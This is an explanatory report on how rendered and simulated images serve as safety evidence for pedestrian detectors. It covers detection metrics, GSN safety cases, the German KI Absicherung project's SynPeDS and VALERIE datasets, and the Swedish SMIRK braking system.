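# Synthetic and Simulated Data as Evidence for the Safety of Real-World Driving Perception

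## Why pedestrian detectors are tested on images that no camera took

A pedestrian detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image from a car's camera and reports where there are people in it. Emergency braking and automated driving both depend on such programs, so anyone putting such a car on the road needs evidence that its detector rarely overlooks a person. Most of that evidence comes from recordings of real streets, but some comes from synthetic data, which is sensor data (here mostly camera images) produced by a renderer or generative model instead of a physical sensor. The publicly funded German project KI Absicherung tested detectors on rendered pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a complete safety argument for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that a Swedish research team built and that runs in a simulator. A good result on rendered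 streets is evidence of safety on real ones only if there is a further reason to think that the result carries over.

### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

The detector draws a bounding box, an upright rectangle, around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program discards boxes that score below a threshold the user sets. Researchers compare the remaining boxes with the ground truth, which for real images means boxes drawn by human annotators. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Much of today's scoring practice comes from *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, which counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a labelled person exceeds 0.5.

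Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A detection of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels the two boxes cover, which gives an IoU of 0.6 and a hit. At 15 pixels the IoU drops to about 0.45, and the detector now has two errors on its record, a false detection and a missed person. Each box can match only once, so a second detection of the same person is also an error. Two ratios sum up the result:

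miss rate = missed pedestrians ÷ all labelled pedestrians

false positives per image = false detections ÷ number of images

TU Delft uses the same formulas for its EuroCity Persons benchmark, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) applies the miss rate to subgroups of pedestrians. Neither ratio is very informative alone, because a lower confidence threshold finds more people but also produces more false detections, and a car that keeps braking for false detections is unusable. Dollár and colleagues therefore plot one ratio against the other and summarize the curve with the log-average miss rate, a geometric average of the miss rate at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

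The standard score is an average, so it can hide how well a detector finds the pedestrians who matter most, those within the car's stopping distance. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop, and they separately scored detection of clearly visible pedestrians within that distance. Their real test images contained 348 of these pedestrians and 1,269 clearly visible ones further away. The standard score mostly reflected performance on the distant pedestrians, and it ranked the four network designs differently from the score for the nearby ones. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 trained detectors each missed one of the 348 nearby pedestrians (0.29%), and the rest missed none.

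### From a score to a safety case

A miss rate is evidence of safety only as part of an argument about a particular car on particular roads. Engineers call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many of them draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

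*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through an example small enough to show all the parts of an argument, roughly as they would appear in GSN. The top *goal*, a claim, is that the car stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. A *strategy* explains how the argument divides that goal, for instance component by component. One resulting goal is that, from 50 metres away, the detector identifies the people on or near the crossing, misses each of them in at most one frame out of five, and places each within 50 centimetres of their true position. *Context* sets the scope, mainly through the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Here they are UK roads, daylight and variable weather. An *assumption* is a statement that the argument doesn't support,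 in this case that people cross only at the crossing. A *justification* gives the reason for a choice, such as the 50 metres. A *solution* is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report that includes a miss rate.

The notation makes an argument easier to challenge, though SCSC warns that it does not make the argument true. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h if the car loses 20 km/h every second. Such a car stops in three seconds and covers about 25 metres, half the stated figure. This may be a mistake, but it does no harm because the longer distance is the stricter requirement, and a reviewer can find it only because the reason is written down. Industry has since adopted this kind of argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through one for an object detector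 under the international specification on AI in road vehicles.

### Why real recordings run short

Gauerhof and colleagues then looked for evidence in JAAD, a public collection of street videos from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. It contained no UK crossings, no fog, no sunsets and nobody running. In most images the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The team's detector had a log-average miss rate of 29% for people taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The team could not check the one-in-five-frames requirement.

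More driving would fill some of these gaps, but labelling the footage takes a lot of work. Dollár and colleagues report spending about 400 hours labelling 2.3 hours of video, even with a tool that filled in the boxes between hand-labelled frames. Danger is a harder limit than labour, because no test team may send a child out in front of a moving car, and waiting for such scenes to occur by themselves takes too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A software update can then require new evidence.

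Recordings also cannot isolate a cause. A foggy morning differs from a clear one in its traffic, its light and the people who are out, so a higher miss rate that morning does not show that fog caused it. In a simulator, the tester can add fog and leave everything else unchanged. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this with cars in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*. In one of their two set-ups, the detector found 86.7% of cars in clear conditions and 43.4% in fog. Rain lowered the share by 8.6 percentage points and an overcast sky by 2.7. These are effects of simulated weather, however. A formula produced the fog, and the simulated rain left out how water drops on a camera bend the light.

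### Ways to make a synthetic scene

Game engines such as Unity are the most familiar way to make such images. They draw a three-dimensional world almost instantly, and because the program already stores the position of every object, it can produce exact labels without anyone labeling the images by hand. Gaidon and colleagues generated images with labels for outlines, depth and motion at five to eight frames per second on one desktop computer.

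Physically based rendering uses far more computation per image than game engines do. It simulates how light from the sun and sky bounces between surfaces with realistic material properties and enters a virtual lens, which makes shadows, reflections and cloth look more like they would in a photograph. Game engines have adopted some of the same methods, so the distinction between the two has become less clear.

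A third method copies a recorded scene. Gaidon and colleagues took the positions of the cars and camera from a real drive, placed matching car models in Unity, and added trees and buildings by hand. Each virtual world took about one person-day to build. A real scene and a synthetic copy with the same layout, camera position and labels are called paired scenes, and they allow a direct comparison between real and synthetic images.

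Neural reconstruction also starts from a recorded drive, but here a learned model reconstructs the scene's shape and colours from the recordings themselves. It can then render the street from a somewhat different position, or with a car moved. The result looks photographic because it is derived from camera images, but Lambertenghi and colleagues still class it as synthetic, since no sensor recorded that view.

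Diffusion models need no three-dimensional scene. They turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text, a layout or an existing picture. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes models that generate whole scenes, insert an object into a real photograph, or change the conditions in a photograph while keeping its layout. Because these models don't work from scene geometry, testers have less control over the ground truth and must check that the pedestrian is still at the labelled position.

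### Training on synthetic images and testing on them

Early work in the field was mostly about training. In *Learning Appearance in Virtual Scenarios for Pedestrian Detection*, Marín, Vázquez and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier on pedestrians from a virtual city and tested it on real images from a Daimler test set. It did about as well as a classifier trained on real people. In *Virtual and Real World Adaptation for Pedestrian Detection*, Vázquez, López and colleagues (2014), from the same group, took 1,208 pedestrians from each of two real collections and from the video game Half-Life 2. Training on virtual pedestrians could again match training on real ones, but it also suffered from dataset shift, the loss of accuracy when test images differ in kind from training images. Adding a few real pedestrians restored the accuracy. In *Learning scene-specific pedestrian detectors without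 real data*, Hattori, Boddeti and colleagues (2015) trained a detector for a single surveillance camera without any real pedestrians.

Marín and Vázquez used virtual people only for training and tested their detectors on real photographs, so the results would have shown if the virtual people had been useless. When the test images are synthetic, the test doesn't provide this check.

In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues trained on real images and tested on synthetic ones, rather than the other way round. Their data set, Virtual KITTI, has 35 synthetic videos based on five real drives in and around Karlsruhe, with cars as the only objects of interest. On the videos that copied the real drives without alterations, the main tracking score (which combines missed cars, false detections and mix-ups between cars) differed from the score on the real videos by less than half a percentage point on average.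 But a tracker trained only on these copies scored 63.7% on other real videos, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the five originals.

A data set can look nearly perfect for testing and be plainly deficient for training, and the reverse is at least as likely. A review by Hofmeijer and colleagues cites several studies in which more variety in the training images helped more than greater realism. Images of purple pedestrians on impossible streets may well teach a network something useful, but its miss rate on a thousand of them does not show how often it would miss pedestrians on real streets. The review also found far less research on synthetic test data than on synthetic training data.

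Even the half-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Gaidon and colleagues searched for tracker settings that gave high and similar scores on both videos in each pair. *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) repeated the experiment with a newer version of the synthetic copies and confirmed that such settings exist for every pair. A carmaker cannot choose settings that way, because in the situations that matter there is no real video to tune against. *Virtual KITTI 2* also found that changes in lighting reduced performance less than in the first edition, so the measured effect of lighting depended partly on how the videos were rendered.

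### The gap and the two errors it causes

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a result on synthetic data and the result the same system would give in the corresponding real situation. For a detector it is convenient to write it as a subtraction:

gap = real miss rate − synthetic miss rate

A positive gap means that the synthetic test was too easy and missed failures that occur in reality, an error that Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. A negative gap risks false alarms, where engineers spend time fixing problems that the simulator created and that never recur on a real road.

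Virtual KITTI supplies real numbers for both. Gaidon and colleagues report the share of labelled cars that their detector found, and the miss rate is the remainder. These are the figures for one of their two trackers:

| Video | Real miss rate | Synthetic miss rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001, crowded urban area | 14.5% | 20.5% | −6.0 |
| 0002, urban road and junction | 24.5% | 22.1% | +2.4 |
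| 0006, busy junction | 9.4% | 4.6% | +4.8 |
| 0018, forest road | 1.3% | 5.6% | −4.3 |
| 0020, highway | 10.0% | 13.9% | −3.9 |
| Average | 11.9% | 13.3% | −1.4 |

If a safety requirement allowed the detector to miss at most 5% of cars, the detector would pass on the copy of the busy junction, where it misses 4.6%, but fail on the real video, where it misses 9.4%. The test on the copy would therefore give false confidence. On the forest road, the detector would fail on the copy but pass easily on the real video, so the copy would give a false alarm. Neither error is visible in the average gap of −1.4 points, because gaps of opposite sign cancel.

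Part of the gap may come from the labels rather than the images. Gaidon and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower detection on copies 0001, 0018 and 0020 to how half-hidden cars were labeled, since human annotators treated them inconsistently and the program applied a fixed rule.

The harm a gap does depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A failure-finding claim is that a detector fails under some condition, such as fog. A comparison claim is that one condition is harder than another, or that one detector is better than another, and it still holds if the gap is equally large on both sides. A rate claim is that the real miss rate is below a stated number. At the busy junction, the copy would have supported a false rate claim.

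## How the KI Absicherung project built and used rendered pedestrians

KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led it, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied-research institute, was deputy lead and scientific coordinator. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) lists 24 partners, including BMW, Audi, Opel, Bosch, Valeo and Intel, and puts the budget at €41 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action paid €19.2 million. The partners wanted a method that the whole industry would accept for arguing that a neural network in a car is safe.

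They developed the method on one example, pedestrian detection. A highly automated car has no driver ready to take over in an emergency, and according to fortiss' *KI Absicherung*, carmakers cannot easily transfer their established assurance processes to machine learning. Those processes check software against a specification, but nobody can write a specification for recognizing every person in a crowded street, which is why engineers use a neural network for the task.

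In *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Gimm and Schicktanz (2022) describe how the partners divided the work. One group built detectors, another produced synthetic images, another developed ways to find and reduce weaknesses in the detectors, and another assembled the safety argument. The image group's prototype dataset was also meant to let researchers judge whether synthetic data can replace real data.

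### From a list of factors to a finished image

The dataset is called SynPeDS, short for Synthetic Pedestrian Dataset. In *SynPeDS*, Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) explain how they made it. Hagn's (2024) dissertation from Intel's part of the project, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, reprints their paper and adds a series of experiments.

Production began with an ontology, a structured list of everything in an urban junction scene that might affect detection, such as road users, objects, weather and light. Valeo supplied the layout of a junction where Stöhrstraße meets Bürgermeister-Mertel-Straße, according to its final report, *KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022). The finished dataset uses five junction shapes. DLR searched recorded movements of road users for critical situations and rebuilt the most critical one as a synthetic scene.

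Some of the pedestrian models came from public 3D libraries, and the project partners made others. Early images used 13 figures. The final dataset has 89, or 52 if the same figure in different clothes counts once. Actors in motion-capture suits supplied many of the poses. A program varied clothing, orientation, sky and sun from one frame to the next so that successive images would not be nearly identical.

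Two companies rendered the scenes with different software. Mackevision used the game engine Unreal Engine 4, which could add fog, wet roads, puddles and, in the last deliveries, night scenes with artificial light. BIT Technology Solutions used Blender Cycles, a physically based renderer. Stauner and colleagues explain that they did not know how realistic an image has to be for training and testing a detector, so they wanted this second set to simulate light as accurately as possible. The two sets also differ in weather effects and in some of their labels, so a difference between a detector's scores on them could not be attributed to rendering quality alone.

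The renderer generates the labels, which include the class of each pixel, the outline of each person, and boxes in two and three dimensions. Motion blur, depth of field and edge smoothing can mix several objects in a single pixel, so the team switched them off when computing the labels. The renderer also labels people who are completely hidden behind something else, which no human annotator could do. A tester has to exclude these people, or the detector will be marked as missing pedestrians that no camera could see.

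Each pedestrian also comes with metadata. Identification numbers link the person in the image to the 3D figure, the motion recording and the sensor. More than 50 further entries cover details such as the person's position, the direction of the head and hips, how much of the body is hidden and by what type of object, and the colour contrast with the background. Other entries give the height and direction of the sun and the wetness of the road. The earliest deliveries have much less of this information.

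### Scenarios built around danger

Some scenes follow the emergency-braking tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road from between two parked cars. Stauner and colleagues varied 13 factors in this scene, including the pedestrian's figure, pose, position and rotation, the types and colours of the parked cars, and the direction and height of the sun.

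With ten values for each of the 13 factors, there would be ten trillion combinations, too many to render. The team therefore used a three-wise test plan, in which every combination of values for any three factors occurs in at least one image. With ten values per factor, such a plan needs at least 1,000 images. The project used its own lists of values, and its plan had more than 16,000 images. The plan may still miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions coincide, for example a crouching child in dark clothes in front of a dark car under a low sun.

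The plan is good for finding failures but useless for estimating failure rates in traffic, however realistic the images are. It deliberately includes rare combinations regardless of how often they occur in traffic, so the share of pedestrians that a detector misses in these 16,000 images is not an estimate of the share it would miss on a street.

Most of the experiments on these images used SSD, an older and simpler detector with known limitations. They confirmed that detection depends on contrast with the background and depends heavily on which part of the body is visible. The researchers then used these findings to improve the detector step by step.

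### What the dataset contains and what its makers disclaim

SynPeDS has more than 200,000 frames of 1,920 by 1,280 pixels from a simulated front camera. Some frames have matching point clouds from a simulated lidar (a laser scanner). Its makers state that the dataset "does not claim to be complete or free of bias". They offer it for studying coverage and data distribution, under a licence that also permits commercial use.

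The disclaimer is well founded. When Hagn plotted where the pedestrians stood in the third delivery, they formed two sharp parallel lines, because the scene designers had put everyone on the pavement. As a result, a network trained on these images recognised a person standing in the road but labelled the patch of road underneath as pavement.

Stauner and colleagues grouped the poses in SynPeDS and in PedX, a real dataset, by similarity. They found people lying, crawling and sitting in SynPeDS but not in PedX, and these are the poses a safety tester would most want. However, PedX had more variety in how people held their arms.

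### A generator that follows up on failures

When a detector misses someone in a fixed dataset, the data is often not enough to explain why. Oliver Grau, Hagn and Qutub Syed Sha at Intel built VALERIE, a scene generator that renders new images in response to a failure.

The tester first sets ranges and probabilities, such as the range of street widths or the chance that a person stands on the road. The generator draws a street layout at random, takes buildings, cars and people from a library, and places them by rules that prevent overlap. It then sets the time of day, renders the scene in Blender Cycles and adds camera noise and blur. The detector under test processes the image, and the program compares the result with the labels. If the detector has missed someone, the program can render the same scene again with different lighting.

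Hagn gives the example of a detector that misses a child in front of the car at sunset. A tester using VALERIE can change the sun's position, keep everything else the same, and see whether the detector finds the child at noon. The trade-off is a simple world with flat ground and rectangular street plans.

The images from this work became a second dataset, also called VALERIE, with about 19,000 frames in eight sequences and roughly 150 human figures. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, performed better on images of real streets after training on VALERIE than after training on the much larger SynPeDS, so adding more frames with the same few figures evidently does not help much.

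### Which detectors learned from which images

According to Gimm and Schicktanz, the project developed its basic detectors mainly with its own synthetic images. Testing such a detector on more rendered images can show that a method for finding weaknesses works, but it can't show much about a detector in a production car, which will have learned at least partly from real recordings.

Other experiments used photographs, mostly from Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded largely in German cities, or from CityPersons, which adds pedestrian boxes to them. One is Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis from Frankfurt written in cooperation with Volkswagen. The combinations are easy to confuse, so here they are side by side:

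| Experiment | Network | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked clothing (Hagn) | SSD | SynPeDS renderings | VALERIE renderings |
| Factor correlations (Hagn) | Cascade R-CNN | VALERIE renderings | VALERIE renderings |
| Effect of occlusion (Hagn) | DeepLabV3+ and Detectron2 | Cityscapes photographs | VALERIE renderings |
| Search for gaps in training data (Hagn) | Cascade R-CNN | CityPersons or EuroCity Persons photographs | VALERIE renderings |
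| Weighted training (Hagn) | Cascade R-CNN | EuroCity Persons, then CityPersons photographs | CityPersons photographs |
| Study of 21 factors (Smajić) | Six architectures | Project renderings or CityPersons photographs | Project renderings and CityPersons photographs |

In an experiment on clothing, Grau, Hagn and Syed Sha tested a detector entirely on renderings. They rendered 2,640 images and counted only large pedestrians with less than a quarter of the body hidden, who should have been easy to find. The detector still missed six of the figures at least some of the time. It never found a physician in white hospital clothes, and it often missed a man and a woman in traditional Arab dress. The researchers concluded that such figures were probably missing from the training images. This is a useful diagnosis of a detector trained on only a small number of rendered people, but it is not evidence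 that detectors on the road miss people in such clothes.

The occlusion experiment comes closer to supporting a claim about real detectors, because both networks had been trained on photographs. The researchers rendered about 30,000 frames, each showing one person hidden to varying degrees. Detectron2's performance held steady until about 35% of the body was hidden, while DeepLabV3+'s began to drop at about 15%. This supports the claim that Detectron2 handles partly hidden people better than DeepLabV3+, provided that the renderings do not disadvantage one network more than the other. For both networks, results varied widely between frames with similar occlusion, so the degree of occlusion alone predicts little about how well either network will detect a particular pedestrian.

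### Which factors make a pedestrian hard to detect

Hagn looked at ten properties that might make a person hard to see. These were the horizontal and vertical position of the bounding box, its height and width, the distance to the camera, the number of visible pixels, the share of the body hidden, and three measures of contrast. For each property, Hagn sorted the rendered pedestrians into bins, calculated the miss rate in each bin, and computed the Spearman correlation between the property and the miss rate. The correlation is 1 if the miss rate rises from each bin to the next and −1 if it always falls.

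Distance scored 0.995, visible pixels −0.995 and occlusion 0.993. The simplest contrast measure, the difference in average colour between the person and the immediate surroundings, scored −0.953. Horizontal position made no difference (0.017).

These figures show that detection gets steadily worse with distance and occlusion, at least for this detector on these images. They do not establish Hagn's interpretation that distance and visible pixels have the greatest influence, because a Spearman correlation does not measure the size of an effect. A factor that steadily raised the miss rate from 1% to 2% would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that steadily raised it from 1% to 90%. The properties are also related, since a distant person looks smaller and covers fewer pixels.

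Smajić's study was broader, covering six detector architectures and 21 factors, 17 from earlier research and four new. Smajić counted a factor as performance-limiting if detection clearly dropped at some of its values and a shortage of training examples did not explain the drop. The second condition is sensible because a detector that has seen few kneeling people may miss them for that reason alone. Smajić counted misses only among pedestrians classed as safety-relevant, using a 50-metre radius around the car, and accepted detections with an IoU of at least 0.25, since finding the person matters more here than outlining them precisely.

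By this standard 16 of the 21 factors limited performance. Smajić judged four of them the most severe:

- entropy, a measure of how varied the grey values inside the bounding box are
- the share of the body that is hidden
- boundary edge strength, or how sharply the person's outline stands out
- the ratio of the box's width to its height, which changes when someone sits or spreads their arms

Smajić reached these verdicts by inspecting graphs of detection performance against each factor, so they are informed judgements without a numerical cut-off.

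Both studies suggest that a pedestrian who blends into the background is easier to miss. Contrast matters in Hagn's results, while Smajić rejected "contrast to background" as a limiting factor, but the two measure different things. Smajić calculates how widely the grey values vary within the person and within the background, then takes the difference between the two. A person dressed entirely in black in front of a plain white wall has no variation in either region, so this contrast is zero even though the person is very easy to see. Hagn's colour difference would be at its maximum. Smajić's boundary edge strength would also be high, and low edge strength is one of the four most limiting factors in that study.

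The highest-ranked factor still differs between the studies. Smajić's 50-metre radius may explain part of this, since excluding pedestrians farther away limits how much distance can lower performance.

### Whether the ranking holds on photographs

Neither study establishes how the limiting factors rank for real images. Hagn's correlations come from renderings alone. Smajić also used photographs, but the thesis's abstract names the four worst factors overall, not separately for renderings and photographs. Four of the 16 limiting factors (fog, sky, time of day and wetness) have labels only in the rendered data. Because CityPersons lacked the occlusion labels the study needed, Smajić estimated them with a model. In one rendered example, the model estimated 50% occlusion when the true value was 68%.

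Hagn trained a detector on real photographs, giving more weight to pedestrians who resembled those that another detector had missed in renderings. The log-average miss rate on all pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images fell from 26.89% to 25.35%. This is some indirect evidence that failures on renderings are related to difficulty on photographs, since there would otherwise be little reason to expect the improvement. For heavily hidden pedestrians, though, the miss rate rose from 27.47% to 28.39%.

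Hagn then removed the factors from the weighting in stages. With only the number of visible pixels left, the overall miss rate was 25.93%, so this factor alone preserved most of the gain. Hagn reads that as a clear sign that visible pixels matter most. The order of removal weakens this conclusion, because Hagn kept visible pixels until the end and tested no other factor alone. Distance or occlusion might have preserved as much of the gain.

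### Searching for gaps in a real detector's training

Hagn and Grau also used the renderings to look for people whom a detector trained on photographs had never learned to recognise. They first trained a small classifier to predict, from the ten properties alone, whether a detector should be able to find a given person. They then took detectors trained on CityPersons and EuroCity Persons and ran them on rendered scenes. If the classifier predicted that a person was detectable but the detector missed them, Hagn and Grau suspected a gap in the detector's training data.

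They flagged 23 figures for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the other detector. Many of the figures were sitting or kneeling, and these were often children. One was a man in traditional Arab clothing.

However, the classifier had learned what counts as detectable from a detector trained on VALERIE images and therefore adapted to their rendering, unlike the detectors under test. Those detectors may have missed a kneeling child because their training data contained too few kneeling children, or because of something in how this child was rendered. Hagn concludes that better rendering can guarantee that errors found in such tests come from the detector or its training data and not from the images. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment did not include the photographs of real people in the same poses that would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

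One of the flagged pedestrians was a false alarm. She was a woman pulling a luggage trolley, and the renderer's label included the trolley in her box. The CityPersons detector found her but drew a tighter box around her alone. The overlap between the two boxes fell below the required half, so the scoring program recorded a miss.

A safety team can therefore use these results to decide which real people to photograph next. The results support a claim about a failure on real streets only once that failure has also been observed there.

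### Where synthetic tests entered the safety argument

The project's safety argument starts with a kind of contract for the detector. Engineers have to define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the detector must find one, and how much of the body may be hidden, because "detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague. The contract also states what the detector may rely on, for instance a camera image of known quality and a later component that compares the detector's output with radar and lidar. Finally, it needs a numerical target. One illustrative criterion requires correct detections above a set confidence on 95% of inputs, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios.

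The project's safety researchers did not expect a measured failure rate to be enough evidence for such a number, since a small change in an image can change a network's output and no feasible test covers every case. They also wanted tests for particular weaknesses, evidence that countermeasures taken during development had worked, and evidence that monitors in the running car would catch some of the remaining errors.

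Rendered images suit the tests for weaknesses best, because a tester can vary one condition at a time. They are less reliable for checking countermeasures when the added training images are also rendered. Suppose developers find that a detector misses crouching people, add renderings of crouching people to its training data, and run the same rendered scenes again. The miss rate may fall only because the detector has become better at renderings. In that case, the simulation-to-reality gap differs before and after the change, and the comparison no longer carries over to real streets. The project improved its SSD detector in this kind of loop.

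To produce the evidence, the partners set up what they called evidence workstreams. In each, a developer proposed a countermeasure, a data engineer checked that there were enough suitable images to test it, a test engineer designed the test, and a safety engineer decided whether the result could go into the argument. Nagel's report contains GSN diagrams from this work, including one on how easily a network's output breaks down and a reusable pattern for arguing that a dataset is representative. Representativeness needs the most support when the dataset is synthetic. SynPeDS covers poses that real recordings lack, but its designers chose how often each one occurs.

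Gimm and Schicktanz state that the partners wanted to show how to build a safety argument, not to provide a complete proof of safety for any particular detector.

### Whether synthetic data could replace real data

Stauner and colleagues, who made the dataset, write that synthetic data is for now "only complementary to real data" in developing perception for automated vehicles.

Stauner and colleagues' own measurements fit that view. They trained the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on SynPeDS and tested it on real Cityscapes images, where it reached an IoU (the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels) of 73.3% for people. The same network trained on Cityscapes reached 78.5%. With only the first SynPeDS deliveries, which had 13 figures, the score had been 40.8%. They attribute the improvement to the increased number of figures, which is plausible, although the later deliveries also added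 more frames and more varied scenes.

Training on real photographs and scoring on rendered images is the more relevant direction for testing. The network trained on Cityscapes photographs scored 71.8% for people on SynPeDS, but only about 46% on A2D2 and BDD100K, two other sets of real photographs. A cautious reading is that such scores depend heavily on the camera, the labelling rules and the size of the people in the picture, so a score on one dataset is a poor guide to the score on another, even when both contain real photographs. The scores could also mean that SynPeDS is closer to Cityscapes than some real streets are, but that is a less cautious reading.

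None of these experiments compared a rendered scene with a photograph of the same scene, so none measured the simulation-to-reality gap directly. The question of how realistic an image has to be, which had led the team to build two pipelines, also remained unanswered.

Several parts of the work continued after June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to ASAM, an automotive standards body, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles. A sister project, KI Data Tooling, had used a KI Absicherung dataset before it produced its own images. It also took over another physically based pipeline. Bosch contributed a more detailed model of how a lens spreads light to this pipeline, and Valeo contributed a lidar model that captures the distortion of moving objects during a scan.

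## How the SMIRK safety case confined its claims to a simulator

The KI Absicherung partners wanted results that applied to real cars, so they had to ask how far they could trust their renderings. The Swedish SMIRK team had a narrower goal. It built an emergency-braking system for use inside ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industrial driving simulator, and argued that the system's pedestrian recognition is safe there. The simulator was therefore the system's actual operating environment rather than a substitute for real roads.

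SMIRK came out of SMILE III, a two-year project in which the research institute RISE worked with several engineering firms. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped to fund the project, says in *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* that the project's aim was to demonstrate how one can argue that a system based on machine learning works. *SMIRK*, by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, presents the system as fully transparent so that other researchers can use it in their own work on testing. The team published the source code, the images, the test results and the whole safety argument, so outsiders can check it in unusual detail.

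### From radar signal to braking

When SMIRK's radar tracks an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small, fast, publicly available pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a person, a second network checks whether the contents of the bounding box resemble the training images. A few hand-written rules then reject physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes with full force.

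The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to about 3% of its original size and then reconstructs it. Because the team trained it only on the training set, it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK computes the average squared difference between the picture and the reconstruction, and rejects the object if the result exceeds 0.004. The check runs only for objects at least 10 metres away because it proved unreliable at close range.

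The team calls this mechanism a safety cage. It is meant to prevent ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. According to the hazard analysis in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, missing a pedestrian is the more severe failure, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about a car that suddenly brakes by itself. SMIRK therefore leaves the braking to the driver once the autoencoder has rejected an object a single time, whatever later images show.

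### The six stages of AMLAS

For the safety case the team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet.
2. Requirements: they translate these into targets that they can measure on a network, such as a maximum miss rate.
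3. Data: they specify what the training and test data must be like, then produce the data and check them.
4. Learning: developers train the network and test it on data held back from training.
5. Verification: people who did not develop the network test it on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: engineers connect the network to the rest of the system and test the whole in realistic scenarios.

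Each stage ends with a piece of GSN argument, and the method requires 34 documents and other items of evidence. The SMIRK team produced all of them and believes it was the first to apply the complete method independently of its inventors, although it invited them to give a workshop.

The third stage matters most for synthetic data. Hawkins and colleagues ask that the data have four properties. Data are relevant if they match the conditions in which the system will operate, and complete if they cover the full range of those conditions. They are balanced if no important group or situation is too rare, and accurate if the labels are right.

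### A road fitted to the simulator

SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, running through open green fields. The day is clear and the sun is overhead. The car has clean sensors and drives at up to 70 km/h. Nothing else is on the road except at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The team chose these ideal conditions because it wanted to finish a complete safety case.

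The SMIRK team chose its pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue of ready-made models, whereas the designer of a real braking system would have to find out who walks along such roads. The team selected eight human figures: three women and three men in casual, business casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. For objects that should not trigger braking, it chose a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder.

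The team also wanted the mix of figures to resemble the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, but with a larger share of women for fairness. People aged 19 or younger account for 12% of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden and 12.5% of SMIRK's data, but that 12.5% is one figure out of eight, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt who represents everyone from toddlers to nineteen-year-olds. The team acknowledges that the simulator offered no girls and no female construction workers.

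### How the team generated the images

In every scene, the car stood still while a script moved one figure past it. In 560 scenarios, the figure crossed from the left or the right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In another 56, it walked or ran along the road towards the car or away from it, at one of the same four speeds and in one of seven sideways positions. Each of the eight figures appeared in all 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. The shapes had only 100 scenarios, because they always crossed at a right angle and a fixed speed.

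The simulator recorded ten images a second, and the team divided them by figure:

| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | casual man, business casual woman, business man | cylinder |
| Internal test | casual woman, business casual man | sphere, cone |
| Verification | business woman, boy, construction worker | cube, pyramid |

Using different figures for training and testing was sensible, because the scenes vary so little that the detector might simply recognise a figure it had trained on. But it also meant that the detector trained on only three adults and no children. The team trained it from scratch, rather than starting, as is usual, with a network already trained on photographs.

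The verification set has 208,884 images, 202,712 of them with a pedestrian, but only three different people appear in them. The images come from 1,848 scenarios with about 110 images each, and two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. The number of images is a good measure of how thoroughly the team covered its grid of speeds, angles and distances, but it is little evidence of how the detector would handle a fourth person.

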